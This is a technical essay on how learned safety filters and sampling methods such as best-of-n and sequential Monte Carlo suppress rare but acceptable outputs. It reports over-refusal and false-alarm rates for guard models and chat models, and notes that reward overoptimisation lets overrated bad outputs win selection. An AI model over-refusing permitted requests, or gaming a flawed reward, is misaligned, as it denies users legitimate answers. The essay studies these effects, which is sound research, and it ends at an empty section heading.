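Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate text from filtered language models and compared the ratings with scores from Perspective, a toxicity classifier trained on online comments. After strong filtering, most of the samples that Perspective scored as probably toxic were false positives, because the filter had already removed much of the text that really was toxic. In the output of their most heavily filtered model, 30.2% of the samples with a score above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Filtering harder in response to those scores would have removed mostly acceptable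 text.

Overconfidence is another form of miscalibration. Suppose a developer sets the cost to $-\log a(y)$, where $a(y)$ is the classifier's probability that $y$ is acceptable. At $\lambda = 1$, the weight is $a(y)$. If a calibrated estimate for some unusual class would be 50% but the classifier gives 2%, the weight is 25 times too small at $\lambda = 1$ and 625 times too small at $\lambda = 2$.

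Moving the threshold of a hard filter may not help much. In *How AI Fails* (2025), a teaching demonstration of bias in a toxicity model, the false-positive rate is higher for African American English than for standard English at every threshold except the extremes.

### The limit set by overlap

If the cost model cannot distinguish two outputs, it gives them the same cost, so by the odds rule filtering never changes their relative probabilities. Suppose the model could not distinguish the toxicologist's account from the harmful instructions. The instructions would stay nine times as likely as the account at every filter strength, and a filter that made the instructions a thousand times less likely would also make the account a thousand times less likely.

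*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) turns this into a minimum refusal share for robots. Its filters allow or refuse an action based on the action and a latent, a learned numerical summary of what the robot observes. The paper groups similar latents and actions into cells. If a filter makes one decision per cell, refusing the unsafe actions in a cell means refusing the safe ones too.

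Let cell $j$ contain $a_j$ safe and $b_j$ unsafe actions from the recorded data. A filter that accepts no unsafe action has to refuse every cell with $b_j \geq 1$, so it refuses at least this share of the safe actions:

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j \geq 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

They call $D_0$ the overlap. It is the exact minimum, because a filter that refuses those cells and no others reaches it.

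In the experiment, a planner steers a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze that contains one randomly placed block, which appears only in the camera images. The data come from 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions, and 16.8% of the recorded actions are hazards, meaning the ball touches a wall or the block. If the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes.

The researchers compared three latents computed from the same images. The first comes from the planner's own model, trained without safety labels, the second from the same model with safety labels added to its training, and the third from a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They set each threshold so that the filter accepted about 2% of hazards. They also built 600 pairs of scenes. The two scenes in each pair differed only in the block's position, and the same action was safe in one and a hazard in the other.

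| What the filter reads | Overlap | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent | 0.96–0.97 | 0% | 30% | 39% |
| Jointly trained latent | 0.94–0.96 | 10% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety latent | 0.44–0.46 | 86% | 16% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but many of its runs ended in a collision. In the test of goals reached, the separate encoder ran with a different classifier, which refused 19% of safe actions. The first two encoders received images of the block but discarded nearly all the information about it. This loss mattered more when the filter was strict. With a target of accepting 0.2% of hazards, the three filters refused 67%, 64% and 28% of safe actions, in the order of the table. With a target of 20%, each refused about 4%.

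The overlap is a lower bound on the share of safe actions refused only for filters that make one decision per cell and accept none of the recorded hazards. The trained filters met neither condition, so the one on the planner's latent could refuse only 30% of safe actions despite an overlap of 96%. The overlap also depends on cell size. For the separate encoder it was 0.52 to 0.54 with half as many clusters of latents and 0.37 with twice as many, and it would fall to zero if every action had its own cell. Missing information is also not the only problem, because the same type of classifier refused 26% of safe actions when it could read the full state of the simulation, more than it refused with the separate safety latent. These results come from one maze and one world model.

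The counting argument applies to text and images too, because it requires only items, labels and groups that the filter treats alike, but the percentages don't carry over. A collision is easier to label than a paragraph. A low overlap can also hide the loss of a rare class, because an acceptable class that makes up 1% of the safe examples adds at most 0.01 to $D_0$, even if the filter has to reject all of it.

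Text poses a further problem because the information that separates safe from unsafe outputs may lie outside the answer. If the standard considers intent, the same paragraph about toxic gas may be acceptable in reply to a nurse and unacceptable in reply to someone who has just threatened a neighbor. Mootz and colleagues prove that a second encoder can recover information the first one dropped, but not information the input never contained. A cost model that receives only the answer therefore cannot separate the two cases, however well its developer trains it.

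### Which outputs filters have suppressed

The best-known evidence on text comes from attempts to make language models less toxic. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It measured the loss of coverage mainly by perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives the tokens of a text. One method, which steers the model's internal state away from toxicity, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

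Another method, GeDi, combines the model's probabilities with those of a second model and has an adjustable strength, so it more closely resembles the reweighting filter. Perplexity on African-American English was about three times that on equivalent White-Aligned English with GeDi switched off, and almost 400 times at the strongest setting. Perplexity is a per-token measure, so a gap that large compounds with length and makes a 20-token text in the dialect almost impossible to generate.

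Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to judge continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect. The filtered models strayed from the topic more often when the prompt was in African-American English. Some of the general loss of quality probably came from training the filters on comments like those on news sites and testing them on tweets, but that alone doesn't explain the difference between the dialects. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to annotators misreading the dialect and to many toxic comments being aimed at minorities, which links the names of those groups to the toxic label.

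Welbl and colleagues found similar losses after removing documents with high toxicity scores from a model's training data. Their strictest filter kept 22% of the documents and made the model worse at predicting all kinds of text, especially text about women and marginalized ethnic groups and tweets in African-American English. Only 0.07% of documents were in that dialect before filtering. But among the ethnic categories, text about Hispanic Americans was the easiest for the unfiltered model to predict, and filtering worsened predictions of it the most. A penalty on unfamiliarity would not produce that pattern, so surface features or labels are more likely causes.

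In 2022, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reported a comparable effect in images. OpenAI had used classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures from its image generator's training data, with thresholds set to catch all the bad images even if some good ones were lost. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images broke no rule. OpenAI then trained two versions of an earlier generator, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only men.

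The filters had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. This lowers the ratio of "woman" to "man" by less than 9%, which seems too little to explain the near disappearance of female executives. The loss may have been larger among the images that mattered for that prompt, or training may have exaggerated it. Caption counts across the whole dataset are not enough to tell which happened. OpenAI later reduced the distortion by reweighting the remaining images.

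These filters changed the training data or how a model generates text, and none sampled exactly from $q$. They are good evidence that learned scores penalise certain acceptable classes and that the penalty affects the output. The loss of coverage under exact reweighting could be quite different.

### Refusing a prompt and suppressing an answer

Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 concern refusals or false alarms. Users who are refused an answer know that something is missing, but when a filter suppresses one answer among many, they get a different answer and have no reason to suspect that another existed.

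Adding the same cost to every substantive answer to a prompt does not change their relative odds. But a refusal is also an output, and it usually has a low cost. Suppose the base model refuses 1% of the time and every other answer costs three units more than the refusal. The filtered model then refuses about 17% of the time at $\lambda = 1$ and about 80% at $\lambda = 2$. Common and rare answers lose probability by the same factor. The refusal rate reflects this shared loss, but it does not show whether rare answers lost more than common ones.

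Guard models, which classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, differ widely in how often they raise false alarms. *Exstill* (2026) compares its developers' guard with four public ones on 72,229 items from 21 benchmarks. The false-alarm rates range from 6.8% for Llama Guard 4 to 29.2% for the worst guard, with the developers' guard at 9.8%. Llama Guard 4's rate is low partly because it catches less unsafe content. On English text, it scored 13 to 15 points below one of the leading guards on F1, which combines the share of unsafe items a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

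Refusal rates also vary by language, though they aren't always highest in less common languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports how often three chat models refused harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. Olmo refused 47.9% of them in Czech, 10.2% in Chinese and 6.5% in Amharic. Llama refused 25.0% in Amharic, 11.3% in Czech and 5.9% in Chinese. Amharic had the lowest of these rates for Olmo but the highest for Llama, which suggests that a language's rarity isn't driving the refusals. Olmo's low rate in Amharic could mean that it tells harmless prompts from harmful ones well, or that it barely recognizes harmful ones.

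A learned cost can be too low for one unusual class and too high for another. *AfriGuard* (2026), which tests safety classifiers on African languages, finds both over-refusal and missed harm. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) finds safeguards slightly weaker outside English in a test across several languages. Errors on minority groups also go in both directions. Two of the four classifiers that Wang and Song tested missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Subtracting a fixed amount from the cost of everything unusual would therefore not fix the problem.

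### When a higher cost is right

Some rare classes do have a higher share of unsafe outputs, so a higher cost for them is correct on average. Suppose 60% of the texts in an unusual class are unsafe and the cost model cannot distinguish them from the acceptable ones. If the weight is the calibrated probability of being acceptable, every text in the class gets a weight of 0.4. No better weight is available from that information, but each acceptable text in the class keeps only about 40% as much of its ideal probability as a text that is certain to be acceptable.

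A developer may reasonably be even stricter. If the developer considers letting through one unsafe text 99 times as bad as losing one acceptable text, a hard filter should remove any class in which more than 1% of the texts are unsafe. It would discard a class that is 98% acceptable, which would be correct by the developer's own values.

The image filters are partly a case of this kind. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* says that women were overrepresented in the sexual imagery its filters removed. It suggests that public image data may contain more sexualized pictures of women, or that the classifiers may have learned a bias. To the extent that the first explanation is true, a higher average cost for pictures of women reflected the data, but that cost was still wrong for a picture of a woman at a board meeting. OpenAI reports that making the filters less selective for the later model reduced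 the bias.

The defense is much weaker for dialect. Welbl and colleagues had people rate their models' continuations of tweets in African-American and White-Aligned English, with 100 samples per model and dialect. The raters found similar levels of toxicity for both dialects, before and after filtering, whereas Perspective had scored the continuations of African-American English as clearly more toxic. At least in that sample, Perspective's higher scores did not correspond to more harm.

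Even a cost that is correct on average may be higher than necessary, because the average depends on what the cost model can distinguish. In the maze, the filter on the planner's latent refused the action in both scenes of 484 of the 600 pairs. It could not distinguish the scenes, so no better option was available to it than treating them alike. The separate encoder, given the same images, distinguished the scenes in 86% of the pairs. Before defending a high cost because a class is usually dangerous, a developer should check whether a better cost model could identify the safe members of that class from the same input.

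## What changes when the filter can draw only a limited number of samples?

The probabilities calculated so far for the toxicologist's account, R, apply to a system that samples exactly from $q$. In practice, a system draws a limited number of candidates from the base model, scores them and returns one. R can then be somewhat more likely than under $q$ or far less likely, depending on how the system chooses among the candidates.

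### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws one output $y$ at a time from the base model and accepts it with probability $e^{-\lambda c(y)}$, repeating until it accepts one. Costs cannot be negative, because the acceptance probability would then exceed 1. At $\lambda = 1$, the filter accepts the usual warning A every time, the fuller warning B 61% of the time, R 14% of the time and the harmful instructions U 2% of the time. Accepted outputs follow $q$ exactly, so the filter returns R with probability 0.0016.

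Exact sampling takes $1/Z$ attempts on average when the lowest cost is zero. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that the running time depends on the largest ratio of an output's target probability to its base probability, and that this ratio can grow exponentially with output length. A safety filter often avoids this problem because the base model's usual answers are acceptable. In the cleaning-products example, $Z$ is 0.86, so the filter needs only 1.16 attempts on average.

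A cost trained only on comparisons has no natural zero, so the developer has to guess the lowest cost. Guessing too low wastes attempts, while guessing too high gives the same weight to every output whose cost is below the guess. If the developer treats 0.5 as the minimum in the example, A and B always pass, R rises from 0.0016 to about 0.0025, and U rises from 0.0019 to about 0.0030.

The filter needs many attempts when most of the base model's answers to a prompt are unsafe. If only 2% are acceptable and the filter recognizes them perfectly, it needs 50 attempts on average, and with a cap of 20 it finds no acceptable answer 67% of the time. The effect on rare answers depends on what the system does then. If it refuses, every acceptable answer, common or rare, keeps 33% of the probability it would have with unlimited attempts. The version of rejection sampling in *Is Best-of-N the Best of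 Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) instead returns a fresh draw from the base model. That preserves some variety, but here it would make 65% of the answers unsafe. The method is meant for improving answer quality in general, where an unfiltered answer is merely mediocre.

### Choosing from a pool

Another approach is to draw $n$ outputs from the base model and return one at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Statisticians call this importance resampling. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the simplest way to sample from a reweighted language model. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) calls it soft best-of-n when the weights are exponential.

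Whatever the selection rule, the system can't return an answer that isn't in the pool. An output with base probability $p$ appears in a pool of $n$ at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

which is about 15% for R with $n = 16$. Getting R into the pool 95% of the time takes about 300 draws. For an acceptable class with one chance in a million, a pool of 16 contains it about 0.0016% of the time.

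The ideal filter returns R only 1.1% of the time, well below the 15% ceiling for a pool of 16, so the ceiling doesn't prevent R from having its ideal probability. It becomes a problem when the filter has to raise R's probability a lot, as when most base outputs are unsafe and their probability must shift to the acceptable ones. As a rough guide, the pool needs more than $1/P_{\text{acc}}$ draws.

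A common check on a pool is its effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where the $w_i$ are the weights of the draws, rescaled to add up to one. It equals $n$ when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single draw dominates. For the example at $\lambda = 2$, a pool of 16 has an ESS of roughly 14, although R has lost about 98% of its ideal probability. A pool of 16 copies of A has a perfect score. The ESS measures how uneven the weights are among the outputs in the pool, so it can't register outputs that the pool lacks.

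How close does a finite pool come to $q$? A lemma in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives a lower bound on the probability $P_n(y)$ that the procedure returns $y$. In terms of cost, it is

$$P_n(y) \;\geq\; \frac{p(y)\,e^{-\lambda c(y)}}{\frac{1}{n}e^{-\lambda c(y)} + \frac{n-1}{n}Z}.$$

If the weight of $y$ is below the average weight $Z$, the denominator is smaller than $Z$ and the bound is higher than $q(y)$. A small pool therefore reduces the probability of penalized outputs less than exact reweighting does, because an output such as R is sometimes drawn alongside other low-weight samples. With $n = 4$ and $\lambda = 1$, the probability of R is 0.0021 instead of 0.0016, and that of U is 0.0028 instead of 0.0019.

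The main theorem bounds the forward KL:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,P_n) \leq \log\left(1 + \frac{\text{CV}^2}{n}\right),$$

where CV is the standard deviation of the weights under the base model divided by their mean. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and no faster rate is possible in general. In the example it is 0.03 nats for $n = 4$. By itself, a divergence of 0.03 would be compatible with the almost total loss of an output as rare as R, so the lemma is the better protection here.

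A strong filter needs a very large pool to guarantee a small divergence. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the divergence is guaranteed to be at most $\epsilon$ when the number of draws $n$ satisfies $n \geq (e^{\lambda}-1)/(4\epsilon)$. At $\lambda = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is about 550,000 draws. This is the worst case, and many cost functions would need fewer draws.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* illustrates the result with three symbols that have base probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Exponential reweighting gives the highest possible average reward at each KL divergence from the base distribution. Soft best-of-n comes close to that optimum if the filter is not too strong for the pool. Ordinary best-of-n, which always returns the best-scoring draw, falls well short of it until $n$ reaches about 50.

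In this example the rarest symbol has the highest reward, which is the opposite of R's situation. Best-of-4 returns it about 19% of the time, nearly four times its base probability. If the reward order were reversed, best-of-4 would return it only if all four draws were that symbol, which would happen about six times in a million.

### Best-of-n on the four answers

Best-of-n is popular because it is so simple: draw $n$ outputs and return the one with the lowest cost. It has no $\lambda$, so the number of draws also sets the filter strength. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its exact distribution. Let $G(y)$ be the probability that a base-model draw costs at least as much as $y$, and $G_-(y)$ the probability that it costs strictly more. Then best-of-n returns $y$ with probability

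$$G(y)^n - G_-(y)^n.$$

The first term is the chance that none of the draws beats $y$, and the second removes the cases in which $y$ never came up. R is selected only if every draw is R or U and at least one is R. With four draws, that probability is $0.10^4 - 0.09^4$, or about 0.00003. R's base probability was 0.01, so its probability of being selected is 0.3% of the ideal. A user would need about 87,000 answers, each requiring four draws, for a 95% chance of seeing R.

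| Method | Probability of R | Probability of U |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal filter | 0.011 | 0 |
| Exact reweighting, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.0016 | 0.0019 |
| Soft best-of-4, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.0021 | 0.0028 |
| Exact reweighting, $\lambda = 1.85$ | 0.00029 | 0.00007 |
| Best-of-4, learned cost | 0.00003 | 0.00007 |
| Best-of-4, perfect binary cost, random tie-breaking | 0.011 | 0.00007 |

Best-of-4 and exact reweighting at $\lambda = 1.85$ suppress U equally, but best-of-4 makes R more than eight times rarer because best-of-n uses only the order of the costs. If R's cost were 0.51, just above B's, instead of 2, exact reweighting would treat R and B almost alike, but best-of-4 would suppress R exactly as much as before.

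The loss almost disappears if a perfect binary cost replaces the learned one. Best-of-4 then picks at random among the acceptable draws and fails only if all four draws are U, so each acceptable answer keeps a share $1-(1-P_{\text{acc}})^n$ of its ideal probability, which is 99.99% here. The tie-breaking has to be random, because favoring the most probable text would restore the order A, B, R and again return R with a probability of 0.00003.

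Real texts seldom tie on a graded cost, and each one has a tiny probability, so the formula simplifies and best-of-n multiplies a text's probability by about $nG^{n-1}$, where $G$ is the share of base-model draws that score worse. With 16 draws, a text in the middle of the ranking becomes about 2,000 times less likely, and only texts in the top 17% become more likely. But a class of texts whose scores are distributed like those of base-model draws overall keeps its total probability, since its best-scoring members gain what the others lose. A class whose scores cluster even slightly below the top, because of a shared scoring error, can lose almost all of its probability.

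### Why the KL bound is little comfort

Many researchers had used $\log n - (n-1)/n$ as the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model. Beirami and colleagues show that it is only an upper bound:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{best-of-}n\,\|\,p) \leq \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 4$, the bound is 0.64 nats, and the true divergence in the example is 0.21. The bound is nearly exact when $n$ is small and every output is very improbable, as with long texts. When the best-scoring output is common, the true divergence can be much smaller than the bound.

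Their simplest example has two equally likely outputs, one scoring 0 and the other 1. Best-of-n returns the worse one with probability $2^{-n}$, about one in a million for $n = 20$, but the KL divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. Likewise, with the four answers, the divergence stays below 0.223 nats, the value for a system that always gives A, however many draws the system makes. But with 16 draws, R's probability is less than one in $10^{16}$.

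Beirami and colleagues remark that a small KL divergence is desirable because it implies that the model largely keeps its capabilities. This is reasonable for the model's usual behavior, but losing rare answers barely changes the divergence, just as under exact reweighting.

### More draws can also lower quality

So far the cost function has given every acceptable answer a lower cost than the unsafe one. Huang and colleagues study the more general case where the scores contain errors. They assume a true reward $r^*$ between 0 and some maximum (taken as 1 here) and a learned reward with mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$, measured on outputs from the base model. The regret is how far the system's average true reward falls below that of some better comparison model $m$. The reward can measure any kind of quality, including mathematical correctness or safety.

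Their bound depends on the coverage coefficient,

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim m}\left[\frac{m(y)}{p(y)}\right],$$

which measures how hard it is to find the comparison model's outputs by sampling from the base model. ("Coverage" here describes the base model, so it is not the same as tail coverage.) If $m$ is the ideal filter $p^*$, then $C = 1/P_{\text{acc}}$, or 1.1 in the example. For a model that always gives R, it is 100.

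Leaving out constant factors, the regret of best-of-n is at most

$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon,$$

once $n$ is larger than a constant times $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The first term falls as $n$ grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term rises. Huang and colleagues prove that it is no artifact of the analysis, since for any error $\varepsilon$ and large enough $n$ there are cases in which the regret really does grow like $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors.

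The average error can be small even if the scores of a few rare outputs are badly wrong. Suppose one output in a thousand is bad and has a reward that is too high by 1. This adds 0.001 to the mean squared error. A single draw returns the bad output 0.1% of the time, but if the error ranks it above all other outputs, best-of-1000 returns it 63% of the time. For a safety filter, the dangerous error is giving an unsafe text too low a cost.

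Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through an exact case with five outputs, two of them rare, poor and overrated. Without selection, the average true reward is 0.31. As the number of samples $n$ grows, the average rises to a peak of about 0.68 (at $n = 8$, by the formula) and then falls toward 0.10, because the most overrated output is selected almost every time, despite a base probability of only 0.005. The best output is then almost never selected, although it is not rare, with a base probability of 16%. Huang and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in real models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n improved and then declined as the number of candidates increased.

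Softening the selection can help. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reports that soft best-of-n can reduce this kind of over-optimization when the reward model is weak. Huang and colleagues propose a different remedy, which they call inference-time pessimism. In terms of cost, it replaces the exponential weight with

$$\frac{\max(0,\ \Lambda - c(y))}{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets how cautious the method is and the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The weight rises only in a straight line as the cost falls, so no single output can take over as easily. For a fixed $\beta$, the guarantee on its regret doesn't get worse however many samples it draws.

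The effect on R would depend heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta = 3$, the cutoff $\Lambda$ is about 3.4, so the filter removes U completely and leaves R with a probability of 0.0046, or 42% of its ideal share. With $\beta = 1$, the cutoff is about 1.2, and the filter removes both R and U. The good result at $\beta = 3$ requires a cutoff between the costs of R and U, and a developer who knew where to place it could use a hard filter instead.

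Regret is also a poor measure of coverage. If all acceptable answers have the same true reward, a system that always gives the usual warning has no regret. The theory explains why a larger pool can let more bad answers through, but a method can satisfy the theory's guarantees without ever returning R.

### Deleting an answer before it is finished

All these methods wait for complete outputs. Sequential Monte Carlo, or SMC, saves effort by judging them partway through. In the version that Zhao and colleagues describe, the system keeps $K$ partial outputs and repeats three steps:

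1. It extends each partial output by one token.
2. It gives each one a weight based on how much the latest token has changed the prospects of a good final score.
3. It draws $K$ partial outputs from the current set, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, and continues from those.

The third step, resampling, copies promising partial outputs and deletes others. Systems often skip it until the weights become too uneven. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) describes the usual trigger, an effective sample size below a set fraction of the number of partial outputs, and notes that resampling makes the samples less diverse.

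Zhao and colleagues estimate the prospects of a partial text with what they call a twist function. The best possible twist is the average final weight $e^{-\lambda c(y)}$ over all the ways the base model might complete the partial text. Nobody can compute that average for long texts, so they train a model to estimate it. At the last token, the system replaces the estimate with the real weight, which corrects earlier mistakes as long as the relevant partial text is still in the set.

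Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Lineages Alive*, analyze when it is not. If all the partial outputs that descend from one starting point hold a share $w$ of the total weight, at least one of them survives a resampling of $N$ with probability

$$1-(1-w)^N.$$

Even when 16 unrelated partial outputs have equal weights, only 10.3 of them survive resampling on average. Resampling also makes all the weights equal again, so the effective sample size (ESS), the standard diagnostic, returns to its maximum immediately after the other outputs are lost.

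Resampling is still fair on average, since an output that vanishes in one run will have extra copies in another. A lasting bias arises when the early estimate is wrong and the set is small. Suppose one of 16 partial outputs is the beginning of a toxicologist's account, and all 16 will deserve the same final weight. Halfway through, the twist function wrongly scores the account low because of its vocabulary, giving it a hundredth of the weight of each of the others. The account survives one resampling about 1% of the time. If it survives, the final correction gives it an 87% chance of being the answer. Overall, the system returns it about 0.9% of the time instead of 6.25%, because the correction can't make up for the runs in which the account is already gone.

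Losses in practice can be much larger than in the equal-weight case. Ahmadi and colleagues ran SMC with 16 partial outputs on two diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens a block at a time instead of writing from left to right. On GSM8K, an average of 5.2 of the original 16 still had descendants at the end with one model, and only 1.1 with the other.

They then changed the resampling in two ways. One rule lets the weights remain unequal after resampling, up to a limit, so a weak partial output can continue with a low weight. The other raises very low weights to a sixteenth of the highest before resampling. On GSM8K, the number of surviving starting points rose from 5.2 to 10.0 with the first model and from 1.1 to 4.4 with the second. The share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 16 rose in each of twelve combinations of model, scoring method and benchmark,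 by 1.8 to 25.6 percentage points.

This is good evidence that early deletion loses correct solutions, but the tasks were mathematics and programming. In eight of the twelve combinations, the weight was the model's own confidence, which favors familiar text just as a penalty on unfamiliarity does. The other four used a separate reward model and also improved. In a safety filter, a minimum weight would keep unsafe beginnings as well as unusual acceptable ones, so the outcome would depend heavily on the final score. Even in these tasks, the final choice limited the benefit. Accuracy rose in eleven of the twelve combinations, but the confidence intervals for six of the differences included zero.

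*Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes a similar early commitment, again in mathematics, to imperfect scores of partial solutions. Better resampling may help only to a limited extent. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions under which SMC samples accurately, but also a limit that applies to every method of this family. In the paper's experiments, the conditions predicted sampling error well but final accuracy less reliably. Sampling error is more relevant to rare acceptable answers.

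### Going back

A simpler alternative to SMC keeps one partial output and reweights each possible next token by its estimated chance of leading to an acceptable output. With perfect estimates, this samples exactly from $q$. Rohatgi and colleagues show how small errors in the estimates build up. In their example, the base model writes strings of the letters a, b and c at random, and any string containing c is forbidden. The estimate is correct except that it is too high by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ whenever the latest letter is a. Each step therefore favors a over b by that factor, and the errors multiply. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the string has 100 letters, the string made up entirely of b's is sampled with only 0.8% of its probability under $q$.

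Their algorithm, VGB, is a random walk that can remove tokens as well as add them. At each step, it stays where it is half of the time, which helps the walk converge. Otherwise, it either adds a token, with a probability proportional to the token's base probability times the estimated prospects of the longer text, or removes the last token, with a probability proportional to the estimated prospects of the current text. If the estimate for a partial output is too high, the walk moves to it too often but also leaves it too often, and in the long run the two errors cancel.

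The stronger of two guarantees assumes that every estimate is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the truth and that the system has the exact final weights. A reweighting filter can meet the second condition because it can compute $e^{-\lambda c(y)}$ for any finished text. For outputs of $H$ tokens, the walk then needs about $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4\log(1/\delta)$ steps, apart from smaller factors, for its finished outputs to be within total variation distance $\delta$ of $q$. If a run stops at an unfinished text, the system tries again. Setting $\delta = 0.0001$ would guarantee R a probability of at least 0.0014 at $\lambda = 1$, compared with 0.0016 under $q$. Protecting rarer outputs requires a smaller $\delta$, but this adds few steps because the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$. Large errors in the estimates add many more. If the estimates for the beginnings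 of R were off by a factor of 100, the term $(1+\varepsilon)^4$ would be 100 million.

The other guarantee requires the estimates to be good only on average, and it no longer requires exact final weights. It is explicitly about coverage. If $\hat q$ is the distribution of the walk's outputs, then

$$\Pr_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{q(y)}{\hat q(y)} > \frac{48H(1+\varepsilon)^2}{\delta}\right] \leq \delta.$$

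Apart from a set of outputs with total probability $\delta$ under $q$, no output becomes rarer by more than the stated factor, but a rare class can fit entirely within that set. At $\lambda = 1$, the bound is guaranteed to cover part of R only if $\delta$ is below 0.0016. With $\delta = 0.001$, $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound still allows an output to become nearly six million times rarer. The theorem rules out a collapse that gets exponentially worse with length, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will see an output from R.

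Both guarantees compare the walk with $q$, so a bad cost still affects R in full. The experiments on variety are encouraging but small, and they concern correct outputs, not safe ones. When the task was to complete strings of balanced brackets, no competing setting beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different correct answers. When a small language model wrote test cases for Python code, 37.4% of VGB's correct outputs were distinct, compared with 37.0% for token-by-token reweighting, a difference within the margin of error. The lengths of VGB's test cases were closer to the target distribution. The guarantees don't cover these runs, which saved time by stopping the walk at its first complete output.

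## What happens when the reweighted distribution is trained into the model?

A sampling filter repeats its work for every request. In one experiment by Kim and colleagues, only about one base-model output in 435 met the requirement, so rejection sampling needed hundreds of attempts per answer. Training the model to follow the reweighted distribution $q$ moves that work to development, after which each answer takes a single draw.

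The trained model, $m$, only approximates $q$, so the toxicologist's account, R, can lose probability twice:

$$\frac{m(R)}{p^*(R)} = \frac{m(R)}{q(R)} \times \frac{q(R)}{p^*(R)}.$$

The learned cost and the filter strength determine $q(R)/p^*(R)$, which is 14% at $\lambda = 1$, and training determines $m(R)/q(R)$. If $m(R)/q(R)$ is one third, the model trained at $\lambda = 1$ gives R about 5% of its ideal probability.

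### Why training misses the target

Even a very simple filter is hard to train into a model. Kim and colleagues give the example of a rule that a text must not contain the word "bad". A developer could fine-tune the model on its own outputs that lack the word. This would make the word less likely but not impossible, because standard language models give every token a nonzero probability. The developer could instead block the word at every step and rescale the probabilities of the other tokens, which enforces the rule but distorts the distribution. If an opening leads to "bad" 90% of the time, the ideal filter $p^*$ makes that opening much less likely, whereas blocking the word leaves it as likely as before.

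They also prove that no training method can solve the problem in general, assuming P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some puzzles have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly. Suppose the base model writes a puzzle followed by an attempted solution, and the filter keeps only correct solutions. A model that matched $p^*$ exactly would give a puzzle some probability only if the puzzle had a solution. Anyone could then quickly check whether a puzzle was solvable, which contradicts the assumption. This is a worst-case result, so it leaves open how far a trained model will be from $p^*$ on ordinary text.

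### Two ways to be wrong

If the model can't match the target, the training objective determines which errors it makes. Suppose a model recommends a medicine and then a dose. The acceptable answers are 500 mg of medicine A and 5 mg of medicine B, and $p^*$ gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. The model is too simple to make the dose depend on the medicine, so it can only set one probability for A and another for 500 mg.

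Ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(m\,\|\,q)$. For this example, let $q$ give each unacceptable combination a probability of 0.001 and divide the rest between the acceptable ones in the ratio 9 to 1. A developer can also minimize the forward KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,m)$. The best fits are:

| Answer | Ideal filter $p^*$ | Forward KL fit | Reverse KL fit |
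|---|---|---|---|
| A, 500 mg | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.998 |
| B, 5 mg | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0000013 |
| A, 5 mg (too little) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0011 |
| B, 500 mg (overdose) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0011 |

The reverse KL fit almost never produces answers with B, because this model can't produce them without usually getting the dose wrong. Its answers are safe, but it has dropped one of the two acceptable ones. The forward KL fit still produces answers with B, and 18% of all its answers are unacceptable.

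Forward KL leaves B's correct dose with only a tenth of its ideal probability here, although researchers often describe it as covering the whole target. Forward KL becomes infinite if the model gives an acceptable output zero probability, but it rises fairly little when a rare one becomes rarer. In the cleaning-products example, cutting R from its ideal 1.1% to 0.11% and distributing the lost probability proportionally among the other acceptable answers gives a forward KL of only 0.015 nats.

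### When a less faithful model wins

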